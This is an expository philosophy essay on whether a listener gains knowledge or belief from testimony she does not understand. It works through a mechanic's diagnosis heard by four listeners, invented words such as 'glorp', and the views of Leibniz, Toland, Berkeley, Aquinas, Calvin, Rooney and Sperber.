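# What a listener gains from believing testimony they do not understand

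## Four ways of not understanding what one is told

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine, distant places or other people's lives comes from somebody else's word. Philosophers call this source of belief testimony, and the epistemology of testimony asks when beliefs based on it are justified and when they amount to knowledge. Much of the literature uses examples that the listener easily understands, such as a friend saying that the bakery is closed or that he has a new puppy. A great deal of real testimony is harder to understand. A patient hears the name of her disease from a doctor, a pupil copies down a law of physics, or someone reads a machine's answer to a question in mathematics, and each accepts it while understanding little of it. It is open to dispute whether such a person gains knowledge, a belief with very little content, or no belief on the matter at all.

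### Testimony, propositions and knowledge

In philosophy, testimony is any telling, spoken or written, that someone offers to a listener as true, in or out of court. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, C. A. J. Coady counted a statement as testimony only if the speaker is competent to make it truly and offers it as evidence to people who need some. Critics reply that a man who announces that humans spontaneously combust all the time has also testified, even if his word is worthless. Jennifer Lackey's definition is broader still. One half of it counts words as testimony if the listener reasonably takes them to convey information, whatever the speaker intended, so it can include answers from machines.

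If all goes well, a listener takes away a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines propositions as "the sharable objects of the attitudes and the primary bearers of truth and falsity", where the attitudes are believing, doubting and so on. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. It is true or false, and it can be expressed equally well in other words or another language. The German logician Gottlob Frege, who called propositions "thoughts", held that the same thought can be present to more than one mind. Testimony needs something like this, since the listener is supposed to end up believing exactly what the speaker said. Grasping a claim means having the concepts needed to think the proposition it expresses. A person can grasp a claim without believing it, as an atheist does with many claims about God.

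Testimonial knowledge is knowledge that a listener has because someone told them. The article *Testimonial knowledge* requires that the belief rest on the telling, not just be caused by it. Suppose a man croaks "I have a sore throat", and his listener works out from the croak that he has one. She would have learned the same thing from hearing him read out a bus timetable, so her knowledge isn't testimonial.

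Transmission is the passing of knowledge from speaker to listener by telling. On the simplest picture, if the speaker knows something and the listener believes it on the speaker's word, then the listener knows it too, provided she has no defeater. A defeater is information that removes the justification for a belief, by counting against the belief or against its source. Many philosophers add that a listener can know something from testimony *only* if the speaker knew it. They argue by analogy with memory, since nobody can remember today what she never knew.

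Lackey has a counterexample to each claim. Stella, a creationist schoolteacher, tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because it is in the textbooks. She doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it, but her pupils seem to know it afterwards. In the second case, Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin truthfully says that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn believes him, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows. If she is right, then contrary to the simple picture, a speaker can pass on knowledge she lacks, and a listener needs more than belief in what a knowledgeable speaker says.

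The oldest dispute in the field is over how much more a listener needs before she may believe a speaker. Reductionists, in the tradition of David Hume, hold that she needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not themselves come from testimony. Her justification then reduces to perception, memory and inference: she hears him say it, remembers that he is usually right about such things, and concludes that it is probably so. Non-reductionists, in the tradition of Thomas Reid, hold that she has a standing right to believe what people tell her unless she has a defeater. Reductionists object that this licenses gullibility, since it would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. Non-reductionists answer that independent reasons are too scarce. A three-year-old has checked almost nothing of what her parents say, and a traveller who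 asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about him, but both appear to learn something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a reply from Van Cleve, a reductionist, who accepts the result for small children but points to the thousands of small successful checks adults have made, such as finding beer in the fridge where someone said it would be. Elizabeth Fricker and Lackey take compromise positions. Fricker demands reasons of adults but excuses young children, while Lackey requires modest reasons from the listener and real reliability in the speaker.

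All of this is about trust, and mostly assumes that the listener has understood. Peter Graham's version of the non-reductionist principle covers anyone who "(seemingly) comprehends" a speaker who presents something as true. The "seemingly" extends it to people who wrongly think they have understood, as people often do. According to Begby, in *Lexical Norms, Language Comprehension, and the Epistemology of Testimony*, Sanford Goldberg sets a stricter condition, that the listener have a reliable way of recovering the proposition from the speaker's words. A lucky guess at what the speaker meant would not meet this condition, even if speaker and listener trusted each other completely.

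### One sentence, four listeners

Suppose a mechanic examines a car and tells its owner, "The head gasket has failed." He is honest and competent, and the sentence is true. A head gasket is a thin seal between an engine's block and its cylinder head. It holds the burning gases in the cylinders and keeps the coolant and the oil apart as they pass between the block and the head. Imagine four owners: a tourist, a commuter, a taxi driver and an apprentice mechanic. Each trusts the mechanic, and a bystander could truly say of each, "She doesn't understand it."

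The tourist speaks almost no English. She hears the sentence clearly and could repeat it if she has a good ear. The philosopher Paul Ziff suggested that understanding what someone says is little more than hearing and making out the words. Longworth (2010), in *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding*, finds this extremely implausible if Ziff meant it literally. On that view, Heidegger could lecture in German to people who spoke only English and reasonably hope that they would understand him, provided they had learned to recognise the German words as words. The tourist is in the same position as that audience. She may still learn at the garage that the news is bad, but she learns it from the mechanic shaking his head, much as the other listener learned of the sore throat from the croak. She may also be confident that whatever he said was true, but she can believe that his sentence is true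 without believing what he said.

The commuter is a native speaker who knows only that a gasket is some part of an engine. She is much better off, because she can conclude that the engine is broken, that the car needs a repair and that there will be a bill. But she would have drawn the same conclusions if the mechanic had said "the camshaft has failed". Everything she infers follows from the weaker proposition that some engine part has failed, which she understands and very probably knows. It is doubtful whether she also believes, specifically, that the head gasket has failed.

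There is a decent case that she does. On Goldberg's view, listeners recover propositions by disquotation. A listener takes the speaker's sentence to mean what it would mean if she said it herself, adjusting for words like "I" and "here". The method is undemanding because it has to work between strangers and at the speed of conversation. The commuter can use it as easily as anyone. If "head gasket" means in her speech what it means in English, she has recovered the right proposition, however little she could say about it.

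Pollock (2021), in *Linguistic Understanding and Testimonial Warrant*, thinks that this makes knowledge too easy to acquire. A listener who understands a claim poorly is bad at recognising evidence for or against it, and Pollock argues that in many cases this leaves her belief with too little support to count as knowledge. If the commuter later noticed a creamy sludge on the dipstick, for example, she would not connect it with what the mechanic said. Someone could accept this objection to her *knowing* that the gasket has failed and still grant that she believes it.

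There is no such doubt about the taxi driver. She knows what a head gasket is and what it does. She can put the claim another way ("the seal between the block and the head has gone"), and she can work out that the repair will be expensive, because the part is cheap but the mechanic has to take the top off the engine to reach it. But she can't follow his evidence. He shows her the sludge on the dipstick, a sign that coolant has got into the oil, and she wrongly takes this for proof. Coolant can reach the oil by other routes, and a gasket can fail and leave the oil clean. So he has also pumped compressed air into the cylinders to see how fast it escapes, and tested the coolant for hydrocarbons, which would suggest that combustion gas is leaking into it, but she can't interpret the readings.

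Listeners are often in this situation, and it is a large part of why people need mechanics. The same thing happens in mathematics. In an example from David Owens, one person proves a theorem and tells another, who believes it on the prover's word. Philosophers disagree about what justifies the second person's belief. Some say that she inherits the prover's justification, so her belief rests on the proof at second hand. A reductionist would say that it rests on her own reasons for trusting the prover. Neither account requires her to follow the proof. The taxi driver may still have to decide what to do with her own observations, for example if she has seen no white smoke from the exhaust and had thought the engine sound. Linda Zagzebski, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that an authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons, while Lackey and Katherine Dormandy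 treat it as one very strong reason to add to the rest. On either view, the taxi driver has a definite claim in mind that the reasons bear on.

The apprentice can read the test results and would have reached the same diagnosis without help, but she has no idea why head gaskets fail. For all she can tell, they simply wear out. The most common cause, according to the motoring writer Bumbeck, is overheating, which makes the metal of the block and the head expand too far and pinch the gasket until it gives way. Another is fuel that ignites at the wrong moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know that it is raining just by opening her eyes, while knowing very little about why. Seeing how the causes of a fact bring it about is a further achievement, and the apprentice's belief that this car's gasket has failed is no weaker without it.

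The taxi driver's gap and the apprentice's gap are independent of each other, so the four women can't be ranked in a single order of understanding. A physics teacher, for example, might explain exactly how hot metal crushes a seal but be unable to make sense of the test readings. The tourist's and the commuter's gaps are more basic than either, because nobody can weigh the evidence for a claim, or explain why it is true, if she can't think the claim.

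A rough test is to ask each owner to put the mechanic's news in other words. The taxi driver and the apprentice do it easily. The commuter offers "some bit of the engine's broken", which would be just as true if the gasket were fine and the camshaft had snapped. The tourist can only repeat the sounds. The test is imperfect, since many people struggle to explain words they use well. But a proposition can be expressed in different words, so if a listener can't reword a sentence at all, there is some reason to doubt that she has grasped a proposition. When the taxi driver and the apprentice don't understand the news, then, they have the belief and lack something else, whereas the tourist and the commuter may not have the belief at all.

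### Knowledge, empty belief or no belief

One might give any of three verdicts on the commuter or the tourist, and could easily give a different one for each.

One view is that the commuter knows that the head gasket has failed. A competent speaker told her so, she had decent grounds for trusting him, nothing she has heard counts against it, and it is true. Suppose she then rings her brother, who repairs tractors, and he learns from her that the head gasket has failed. If a listener can know only what the speaker knew, she must have known it as well. Anyone persuaded by the case of Stella will reject that premise, because Stella's pupils learn from a teacher who doesn't believe what she tells them. The argument may also prove too much, since the tourist could make the same call by repeating the sounds from memory, and the brother would learn just as much. One could reply that he would really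 be learning from the mechanic, with the tourist only relaying his words, but the same may be true of the commuter.

Another verdict is that the commuter has an empty belief, a state that looks like belief because she repeats the sentence and defends it, but that has no content beyond the words. If a second garage blamed the camshaft, she might heatedly defend "head gasket". Yet using the phrase is the only thing she does that relates to head gaskets in particular. She worries, calls the bank and looks for a bus timetable because she believes that the engine is broken, and that belief has content of its own.

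The remaining verdict is that she has no belief about the gasket. To believe something is to take an attitude to a proposition, and she can't take an attitude to a proposition she can't think. Her other beliefs can explain the way she talks, so this verdict doesn't require an extra, hollow state. She believes that some part of the engine has failed, that the mechanic knows his job, and that the sentence he used is true. Each of these beliefs has ordinary content and may well be knowledge. On this view, she could have learned a good deal at the garage without learning that the head gasket had failed.

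## Believing that a sentence is true without grasping what it says

The commuter at least knew that a gasket is part of an engine. Suppose a listener knows less than that. Someone she trusts completely tells her a sentence whose nouns mean nothing to her, and she rightly concludes that it is true. The British philosopher Michael Dummett argued in the 1970s that she may still not know what the sentence says, because knowing that a sentence is true is different from knowing the truth it expresses.

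Dummett asked what speakers know when they know a language. One proposal was that they know many facts of this kind: "The earth moves" is true if and only if the earth moves. He objected that a person could know that all such statements are true and still know hardly any of the language. Anyone who understands quotation marks and the word "true" can see that they are all true. For example, "Every glorp is a frind" is true if and only if every glorp is a frind, provided the words mean something, but nobody could learn from this what a glorp is.

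### What a listener can do with a glorp

Suppose a botanist tells a hiker that every glorp is a frind, and the next day that every frind is a mulk. The hiker has never heard any of the three nouns and has nobody to ask. She can still reason as follows.

1. "Every glorp is a frind" is true, because the botanist said it and he is reliable.
2. "Every frind is a mulk" is true, for the same reason.
3. Whenever "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" are both true, "every A is a C" is true as well, whatever nouns replace the letters.
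4. So "every glorp is a mulk" is true.

She understands all four steps because they are about sentences, and the strange nouns occur only inside quotation marks. But the inference fails if the botanist meant one thing by "frind" on the first day and another on the second, as people sometimes do with "bank", and she would have no way of noticing.

She can do a fair amount with her conclusion. If someone offers to bet her at even money that not every glorp is a mulk, she should accept, although she will need someone else to tell her whether she has won. If she finds a jar labelled "glorps", she can correctly write "mulks" underneath. She can also pass the sentence on to someone who understands it. Suppose "glorp" is the local name for a small brown mushroom, "frind" means any mushroom that contains a certain toxin, and "mulk" means anything poisonous. If she tells a friend who knows the words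 and is carrying a basket of glorps, he will throw them away. But the hiker herself can't recognise a glorp, so she could pick some and eat them while sincerely maintaining that every glorp is a mulk.

It would be too harsh to say that she has learned only about words. She can work out that the things the botanist calls glorps, if there are any, are all things he calls mulks, and that is partly a belief about the things. It has content, but very little. A belief of this sort is thin but not empty, like the commuter's belief that some engine part has failed. Together with the hiker's metalinguistic beliefs, which are beliefs about words, it explains everything she does, so there is no need to credit her with a further belief *that every glorp is a mulk*. (Some philosophers hold that a borrowed word can carry its full content to whoever borrows it, and they would disagree.)

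### Leibniz on blind thought

One might object that experts, too, often reason with words without thinking about what they mean. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz observed this in his short 1684 paper *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth, and Ideas*. When he thinks about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, he doesn't consider what a side is, or equality, or the number one thousand. He uses the words in place of the ideas, because he remembers that he knows what they mean and sees no need to explain them at that moment. Leibniz called such thinking blind, or symbolic, and said that people use it in algebra, in arithmetic, and almost everywhere else.

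So a listener's belief can have content even when only words are going through her mind. Otherwise, most of mathematics would be empty. But the geometer can stop at any point and explain what a chiliagon is, while the hiker can't explain what a glorp is. Leibniz described people who temporarily set aside their understanding, but the hiker never understood the word in the first place.

He also saw a danger in the practice. People think they understand the phrase "the fastest possible motion" because they understand each word. But if a wheel turned with that motion and someone lengthened one of its spokes beyond the rim, the end of the spoke would move faster than the rim, which contradicts the description. Relativity undermines the physics of this example but not the point it illustrates. A person could talk about the fastest motion for years, and believe other people's remarks about it, without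 noticing that the phrase contains a contradiction.

### Toland and Blictri

The Christians of Leibniz's time professed that God is three persons in one substance, but few of them could say what "person" or "substance" meant in that sentence. John Locke's theory of language made this look like a serious problem. Pearce (2014) explains in *Berkeley's Lockean Religious Epistemology* that Locke held that to judge is to join or separate ideas, and that people get their ideas only from the senses and from reflection on their own minds. On this view, words that matched no ideas the reader already had would mean nothing to him and could not reveal anything, even if they came from God.

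The Irish writer John Toland, in *Christianity Not Mysterious* (1696), turned this into an attack on the churches. He argued that people can believe only what they conceive, "let God or Man be the Revealer". He imagined a man with infallible assurance that something called "Blictri" exists but no notion of what it is, and asked whether that man could think himself wiser than his neighbours. Ancient Greek logicians had used the word as an example of a meaningless sound. Toland thought the traditional mysteries of the faith left believers no better off than this man. The public hangman in Dublin burned Toland's book, and Toland fled the country, according to *George Berkeley and the power of words* (Oxford University Press, 2017).

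He seems to be right about Blictri itself. The man knows that a certain word names something, and he can do almost nothing with this. He has less to work with than the hiker, who had two sentences to put together. If he says he believes in Blictri, and means more than that the word names something, his belief is about as clear a case of an empty belief as one could find.

Toland's point about Blictri applies to the Trinity only if believers have no idea at all of the doctrines they profess. He supports this premise partly by arguing that a contradiction conveys no idea. He wrote that to say a ball is white and black at once is to say nothing. But he also said that he would not believe even the most sincere person on earth who claimed to have seen a cane without two ends, because the story contradicts the idea of a cane. He could know that only if he understood the story. A listener who sees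 that a doctrine contradicts itself has likewise understood much of it, so she has a reason to call it false but can't also complain that it means nothing to her.

Toland weakens the premise himself in another passage, where he doesn't require a complete idea of a thing to understand it. He says that he understands nothing better than the table he is writing on, although he can't count its parts. By that standard, a churchgoer who knows what a father is, what the number three is, and that God is supposed to have made the world has at least a partial idea of what the creed says. Toland may still be right that the doctrine is false or impossible, but he hasn't shown that belief in it has no content.

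Toland also had a premise about conduct, that what he doesn't conceive can no more influence his actions than a prayer in an unknown language can excite his devotion. This is false as a general claim, since the hiker bets on glorps without conceiving of them. It isn't obviously true of prayers either, because many congregations have been moved by Latin they couldn't follow. But they knew it was a prayer and roughly what prayers are for, and that may be what moved them.

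Toland sometimes asks for much more than understanding. He says that he believes nothing purely on another man's word, "without Evidence in the things themselves". Taken literally, this would rule out all testimonial knowledge, including the taxi driver's knowledge that her head gasket has failed. But he demands less in his own example, where he would readily believe an honest man who told him that a staff stuck in the ground had put out branches, because he can conceive of such a thing and it is possible.

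### Berkeley's reply

In the seventh dialogue of *Alciphron* (1732), George Berkeley gives Toland's argument to Alciphron, a free-thinker. Alciphron starts from the principle that words which suggest no ideas are meaningless. He has looked in his own mind for an idea of divine grace and found none. He concludes that without ideas there can be no assent, and without assent there can be no faith.

Berkeley's spokesman, Euphranor, grants that nobody has an idea of grace but denies that this matters. He compares words to the counters that card players use in place of money. The players agree at the start what each counter is worth, and they don't have to picture the sum each time they use one. This is Leibniz's blind thought again, and it has the same limitation as a defence of the hiker, because the players can exchange their counters for money at the end of the game, while the hiker cannot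 exchange the sentence for its meaning.

Euphranor's next example, force, doesn't have that limitation. He asks Alciphron to shut his eyes and form an idea of force apart from bodies, motion and every observable effect. Alciphron tries for a few minutes and gives up. Yet there are useful theorems about force. For example, if two forces act on a body together, it moves along the diagonal of a parallelogram in the time it would have taken to move along a side under either force alone. People use such theorems to build machines and explain the motions of the planets. Berkeley argues that if people can believe things about force without having an idea of it, they can believe things about grace in the same way. He adds the example of the square root of a negative number, which algebraists find useful although nobody can form an idea of it.

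This is a strong argument against Toland's theory of meaning. For Berkeley, an idea is something like a mental picture, and the example of force makes it very plausible that people can believe a claim they can't picture. It doesn't follow that they can believe a claim they don't understand. The word "force" comes with rules that connect it to weights, directions and speeds, and by ordinary standards a person who can apply those rules knows what force is. The same goes for an algebraist who knows that the square of her symbol is minus one and can calculate with it. But Berkeley's examples from science give no reason to think that a schoolboy who can only copy the symbol from the blackboard believes anything about imaginary numbers.

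By this comparison, belief in grace has some content, but much less than belief in force. Euphranor says that grace destroys evil habits and produces good ones, so the word isn't meaningless like "Blictri". But nobody can calculate what twice as much grace would do, or design a test to tell whether a convert's habits come from grace or just from a stern upbringing.

Two of Berkeley's cases do involve listeners who cannot fully follow what they are told. In one, fashionable people who are too busy to think for themselves hear from clever men that the world is governed by fate, or else by chance, "it matters not which". They believe it without any definite idea of either, and the belief frees them from superstitious fears. But if they don't care which is true, they have probably taken in only what the two claims have in common, that no God is going to punish anybody. They understand that perfectly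 well. The commuter did the same with "head gasket".

The other case is a greedy spendthrift who could make his fortune by one secret breach of trust. Berkeley says that fine talk about the beauty of virtue will not stop him, but a sincere belief in a future state after death will, although nobody can conceive what that state is like. The belief may well stop him, but surely because he thinks he will be miserable there if he takes the money. If a preacher had told him only that every thief is a glorp, he would have taken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to George Berkeley* includes a passage from years earlier in which Berkeley used a similar thought, about people who respond to a promise without an idea of what it promises. Someone who looks forward to "a good thing" may not know whether it is a horse or a house, but she does know what "good" means, so her belief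 has at least a little content.

Berkeley wanted a more general conclusion, that a person can assent to a proposition if its words regulate his will, passions and conduct in the right way. But words can affect conduct without anybody believing them. A marching song in a foreign language might make soldiers walk faster. The effect is evidence of belief only if it depends on what the words mean to the listener, as it does in Berkeley's best cases. On his account, the doctrine of the Trinity is supposed to produce love, hope, gratitude and obedience, but it does so because believers take it to be about a creator, a redeemer and a sanctifier, and they have some idea of what it is to create or to redeem.

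Another of his characters, Crito, gives a better reason for thinking that the doctrine has content. The early church councils used their hard words, he says, mainly to exclude things. One was polytheism, and another was Sabellianism, the heresy that Father, Son and Holy Ghost are a single person under different names. A believer who knows that her creed rules out both of these has grasped something, even if she can't say what is left. (The anthropologist Dan Sperber also uses the Trinity as an example, for a theory of beliefs that people only half understand.)

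Crito also says that the defence doesn't extend to doctrines that imply a contradiction, and he plainly has the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation in mind. However, a believer without clear ideas can't apply that test, so she would have to trust somebody else's word that a doctrine implies no contradiction. Leibniz's wheel shows how long a contradiction can stay hidden in a phrase that everybody thinks they understand.

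Even if Berkeley is right about this, he has defended only belief, not knowledge. Pearce shows that Berkeley agreed with Locke that faith falls short of knowledge, and rejected only Locke's inference that people cannot have faith without the corresponding ideas.

### Implicit faith

The ploughmen and servants whom Berkeley was defending had at least heard of the Trinity. Medieval theologians had also worried about doctrines that a believer has never come across. In *Of The Act Of Faith*, part of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas holds that everyone must believe the main articles of faith explicitly. Lesser matters, such as Abraham having two sons, need only be believed implicitly, which means being prepared to believe whatever scripture contains. Teachers have to believe more things explicitly than simple people do. Aquinas illustrates this with a passage from the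 Book of Job, in which the oxen plough while the asses feed beside them. He takes the asses to be the simple, who should stay close to the learned.

Implicit faith differs a good deal from belief in glorps. A peasant who has never heard of Abraham's sons believes that whatever scripture teaches is true, and he understands that general belief. He would also understand the passage about the sons if someone read it to him, but until then he has no belief about Abraham. Dale Tuggy (2008), in *Dealing with Apparent Contradictions*, makes this point through an imaginary doubter, who tells a churchgoer that she doesn't believe a doctrine whose content she can't grasp. The churchgoer falls back on saying that she is committed to it, because she is committed to whatever her church teaches.

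That seems the right thing for her to say, but the commitment has problems. Aquinas raises the objection that the learned might be wrong. He answers that the faith of the simple is implied in that of the learned only so far as the learned keep to divine teaching. Tuggy finds this evasive, because a ditchdigger could just as safely commit himself to whatever the punk singer Johnny Rotten believes, so far as Rotten keeps to divine teaching. The proviso protects the ditchdigger from error by removing nearly all the information he would have gotten from trusting a particular priest.

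John Calvin attacked implicit faith in his *Institutes of the Christian Religion* (last Latin edition 1559). He asked whether believing could mean understanding nothing and obediently submitting one's mind to the church. He argued that faith is knowledge of God and of God's goodwill towards us, which a person doesn't acquire by agreeing in advance to whatever the church may say. Martin Luther had already made the same complaint with a story about a charcoal burner who is asked what he believes. He answers, "What the church believes," and when asked what the church believes, he answers, "What I believe."

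The charcoal burner's religion is empty, at least as the story has it, because each answer gets its content from the other and neither has any to begin with. Calvin's argument works against anyone whose faith, like his, is entirely implicit. It works much less well against Aquinas, who held that everyone after Christ must explicitly believe in the Incarnation and the Trinity. Calvin also accepted some implicit faith. He granted that much remains hidden from every believer in this life, and that Christ's disciples had a real but undeveloped faith before they understood what he had told them. Both he and Aquinas thought some belief had to be explicit, and their dispute is largely about how much.

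### Rooney on testimony that nobody can comprehend

Explicit belief in the Trinity brings back the original difficulty, because Aquinas thought that no human being in this life can comprehend what God is. Rooney (2020), in *Believing the Incomprehensible God*, uses his account of faith to argue that a listener can still gain testimonial knowledge. Roughly, he argues that some truths about God are beyond human discovery, so anyone who knows them must have them from God's testimony. A listener needs only a minimal understanding of what an expert tells her, which means grasping the basic meaning of the terms and knowing that the expert is using them meaningfully. Believers meet both conditions, since words like "Father" and "Son" come from family life, and God knows exactly what he means by them. If they also rightly trust God, they know what he has told them, although they can't comprehend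 it.

The argument needs the premise that God has spoken and that believers can tell that he has. Rooney describes a circle here, because one would apparently have to know God already to recognise his testimony. Aquinas answers that grace gives believers this recognition, a claim Rooney doesn't try to defend in the paper. Scholars also dispute whether Aquinas counted faith as knowledge. He denied that it is *scientia*, the kind of knowledge that rests on demonstration. Wahlberg (2026), in *How Are Christian Beliefs Justified?*, replies that people who have never been to Australia don't have *scientia* of its existence, but nearly every modern philosopher would say that they know it exists. Wahlberg concludes that faith as Aquinas describes it would count as knowledge today, and notes that Antognazza and Di Ceglie read Aquinas differently.

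Suppose that the believer does recognise God's testimony. Rooney's argument then depends on what he says about understanding, where he relies on a comparison that is weaker than it looks. He says that accepting testimony without fully understanding its content seems parallel to accepting it without knowing the speaker's justification, which listeners do all the time. In an example from Alfred Freddoso's notes on Aquinas's *Treatise on Faith*, beginners in physics take on trust some truths that their teachers have properly established. But a beginner who can't follow the evidence for a law may know exactly what the law says, as the taxi driver knew exactly what was wrong with her car. The beginner's case doesn't support the idea that someone could know a law without knowing what it says.

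Another of Rooney's comparisons helps him more. Aquinas held that a pupil must begin by accepting on trust his teacher's principles, which are beyond him, and will understand them when his education is complete. Faith is supposed to lead to the vision of God in heaven in the same way. This gives pupils a good reason to trust their teachers, but it doesn't settle what they believe in the meantime. A pupil might at first accept only that the teacher's sentence is true, and come to believe what it says a year later, when he has learned what the words mean.

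So the argument applies only to listeners who grasp the basic meaning of the terms, which excludes the hiker. She knows that the botanist is an expert and that he is using "glorp" meaningfully, but she doesn't know even the word's basic meaning. Rooney thinks that doctrines such as the Trinity are, if anything, "too meaningful", in that believers understand the words but can't fully understand what it is for them to be true of God. This is quite different from claiming that people can know what means nothing to them.

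How much a believer gets from the basic meanings is harder to say. Human fathers are older than their sons, and in the fourth century the priest Arius drew the natural conclusion that the Son had not always existed. The church condemned him for it. So a believer who knows what "father" ordinarily means doesn't yet know which of the usual inferences she may draw when the word is about God, and somebody has to tell her case by case. She can say with some confidence that there is one God and not three, and that the Son is not the Father. If God did say so, and she has it from him, this could well be knowledge. It has more content than anything the hiker was told about mulks, but still not much for a doctrine about the inner life of God.

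Rooney also concludes that people may have a duty to accept testimony they don't fully understand, because refusing to believe an expert can be blameworthy, as when someone rejects the scientific consensus in favour of pseudo-science. The hiker has some such duty, and she would be foolish to bet against the botanist. But she can fully meet this duty just by believing that his sentence is true.

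## Sperber on half-understood beliefs

The hiker's belief that the botanist's sentence is true is an ordinary belief about some words. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thinks that by holding such a belief, a person may also come to believe the sentence's content, though in a guarded way that keeps it apart from what she takes for plain fact.

Sperber wanted to explain cases like one he met in southern Ethiopia in 1969, when an old man called Filate asked him to kill a dragon with a heart of gold that lived about two days' walk away. Filate was neither senile nor drunk, and Sperber respected him. Anthropologists report many such cases, and they often write only that the people involved "believe" the claim. In *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, Sperber (1997) argues that the word covers two different things, much as "jade" covers two minerals that look alike but differ chemically.

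### Plain facts and vouched-for sentences

Any creature with a mind needs to keep a record of how things are and act on it. When a mouse registers that a cat is coming, it runs. Sperber calls this record a data-base. A person treats whatever is in her data-base as fact and uses it freely as a premise in working out what else is true and in deciding what to do. He calls these beliefs intuitive, meaning only that the person can hold them without thinking about why she does. Most people believe that sparrows are birds, but few could say whether someone told them so or they worked it out from a sparrow that someone pointed at.

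A mental label reading "I believe this" could not by itself make a person treat an idea as fact. She can wonder whether she believes something, or wish that she did, so the label would have no effect unless she also took it to be true. If that required a second label, the second would require a third, and so on. The mind must therefore have a place where ideas are treated as fact simply because they are stored there.

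People can also think about representations, such as thoughts, sentences and theories. Suppose Mary believes that Peter believes that the Earth is flat. The idea that the Earth is flat is in her data-base in a sense, but only inside a belief about Peter, and she doesn't act on it. She can still reason with it if she is careful. She can temporarily treat it as a premise, infer that the Earth isn't spherical, and conclude that *Peter believes* the Earth isn't spherical.

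Sometimes a belief contains a representation and also gives the believer reason to accept it. Mary might believe, for example, that everybody knows real truffles are expensive. Sperber writes such beliefs as V(R), where R is the representation and V is the context that validates it, which could be a teacher's authority, a divine revelation or a proof. Mary has V(R) as a whole in her data-base as a plain fact. She need not have R there by itself, but she will say R sincerely and agree when other people say it. Sperber calls R, held in this way, a reflective belief.

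On Sperber's account, believing V(R) already amounts to having an attitude of belief towards R, just as someone who believes that the devil's existence is doubtful already doubts that the devil exists. Mary therefore doesn't need a second, empty mental state to believe R.

His everyday example is a traveller who asks a railway clerk when the last Sunday train leaves for Oxford. The clerk says it leaves at 11:45. She now believes, as a plain fact, that he said so and that he knows about trains, so she believes reflectively that the train leaves at 11:45. Very likely she also stores the time separately from her belief about the clerk. She may then believe the same thing twice for a while, and when her companion asks about the train, she can answer on the clerk's authority. Months later she may still remember the time but have forgotten the clerk.

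### Disquotational incontinence

The train example suggests an obvious objection. If people always take what they are told out of its context and store it as fact, a reflective belief is only a stage on the way to a real one. Behind this objection is a view Sperber calls "disquotational incontinence", which holds that whenever someone has a representation R in a context that vouches for it, she automatically stores R in her data-base without the context. An easy argument for this view is that anyone who understands that a context vouches for R seems bound to be ready to infer R, since it is hard to see what else her understanding would consist in.

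Sperber replies first that the burden of proof is on his opponents. Everyone grants that people have a data-base and can think about representations. These already allow people to doubt a claim, or accept it for the sake of argument, without storing it as fact. His opponents therefore have to add a mechanism that picks out the vouched-for claims and extracts them every time. This argument is fair, but it doesn't settle much, because the traveller seems to extract train times without trouble.

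Sperber's older argument, from papers of 1982 and 1990, is about half-understood beliefs. Sperber (2010), in *Believing Maurice Bloch on doubting, doubting him on believing*, gives the example of Bill, who knows little economics and believes that a budget deficit is bad. Bill may believe this firmly, but he has only a limited idea of what follows from it, even in ordinary situations. Sperber calls the content of such a belief semi-propositional. He has compared such content to an address without a street number, which narrows down the possibilities but doesn't pick out a house.

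It would be risky for Bill to reason freely from a premise like that. He might conclude that a government should never borrow to build a bridge, while believing that the bridge he drives over every morning was well worth borrowing for, and never notice the conflict. A well-designed mind would keep half-understood sentences where they can do less harm. Sperber still finds this argument reasonable but admits it isn't quite compelling, since the human mind might be badly designed in this respect.

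Sperber's newer argument doesn't depend on good design. A person can form plain beliefs only from the limited stock of concepts she has at the time, but she can represent much more by quoting, as the hiker did with "glorp". Sperber argues that thought must have something like quotation marks too, because people constantly hear words they don't fully understand and have to think something when they do. They can think of the word with the rider "whatever it may mean", using it as a place-holder for a concept they haven't yet acquired.

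Suppose a teacher vouches for a sentence that a pupil can quote but can't construct from her own concepts. She can't take the sentence out of its context and store it as fact, because she can't represent it without the quotation marks. If there is even one such pupil, disquotational incontinence is false.

### Lisa and Bob

Sperber describes two children in this position. Lisa's science teacher tells her that there are millions of suns in the universe. Until now she has taken "Sun" for the name of a single object, as "Paris" is the name of a single city, so she doesn't know what "a sun" might be. She trusts the teacher. Sperber grants her exactly three new intuitive beliefs:

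- Her teacher, who knows about these things, said that there are millions of "suns" in the universe.
- There are millions of Sun-like things in the universe.
- Whatever he means by "sun", the universe contains millions of them.

None of these is quite what the teacher said. Lisa can guess that suns are like the Sun, but she can also guess that he has something more specific in mind. She can't tell what it is, so she can't rule out that a large enough bonfire would count as a sun.

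Bob's Sunday school teacher tells him that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. Bob trusts her and knows every word in the sentence, but he has only the vaguest idea what it could mean for the three to be one. He gets two intuitive beliefs:

- His teacher, who knows about these things, said that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one.
- It must be true that they are one, whatever this means.

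Bob knows every word in the sentence, but his concepts don't form a complete thought when combined this way. Sperber suspects that the teacher is using at least one of the words in an unusual sense. Both of Bob's beliefs are about the sentence he heard. He has no equivalent of Lisa's belief about Sun-like things, which is about the universe and which she could explain to a friend who had never met the teacher.

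Still, both children will repeat what they heard and mean it, and most people would readily say that Lisa believes there are millions of suns. Sperber agrees, and says that Lisa and Bob believe their teachers' sentences reflectively.

This seems to refute disquotational incontinence, because that was a claim about every case. But it doesn't show that what Lisa has should be called a belief about suns. *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping* takes the opposite view of a similar case. It assumes that a child who lacks the concepts in Fermat's last theorem doesn't believe it, reject it or suspend judgement about it. Moya and Grimaltos (2013), in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, also argue that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it.

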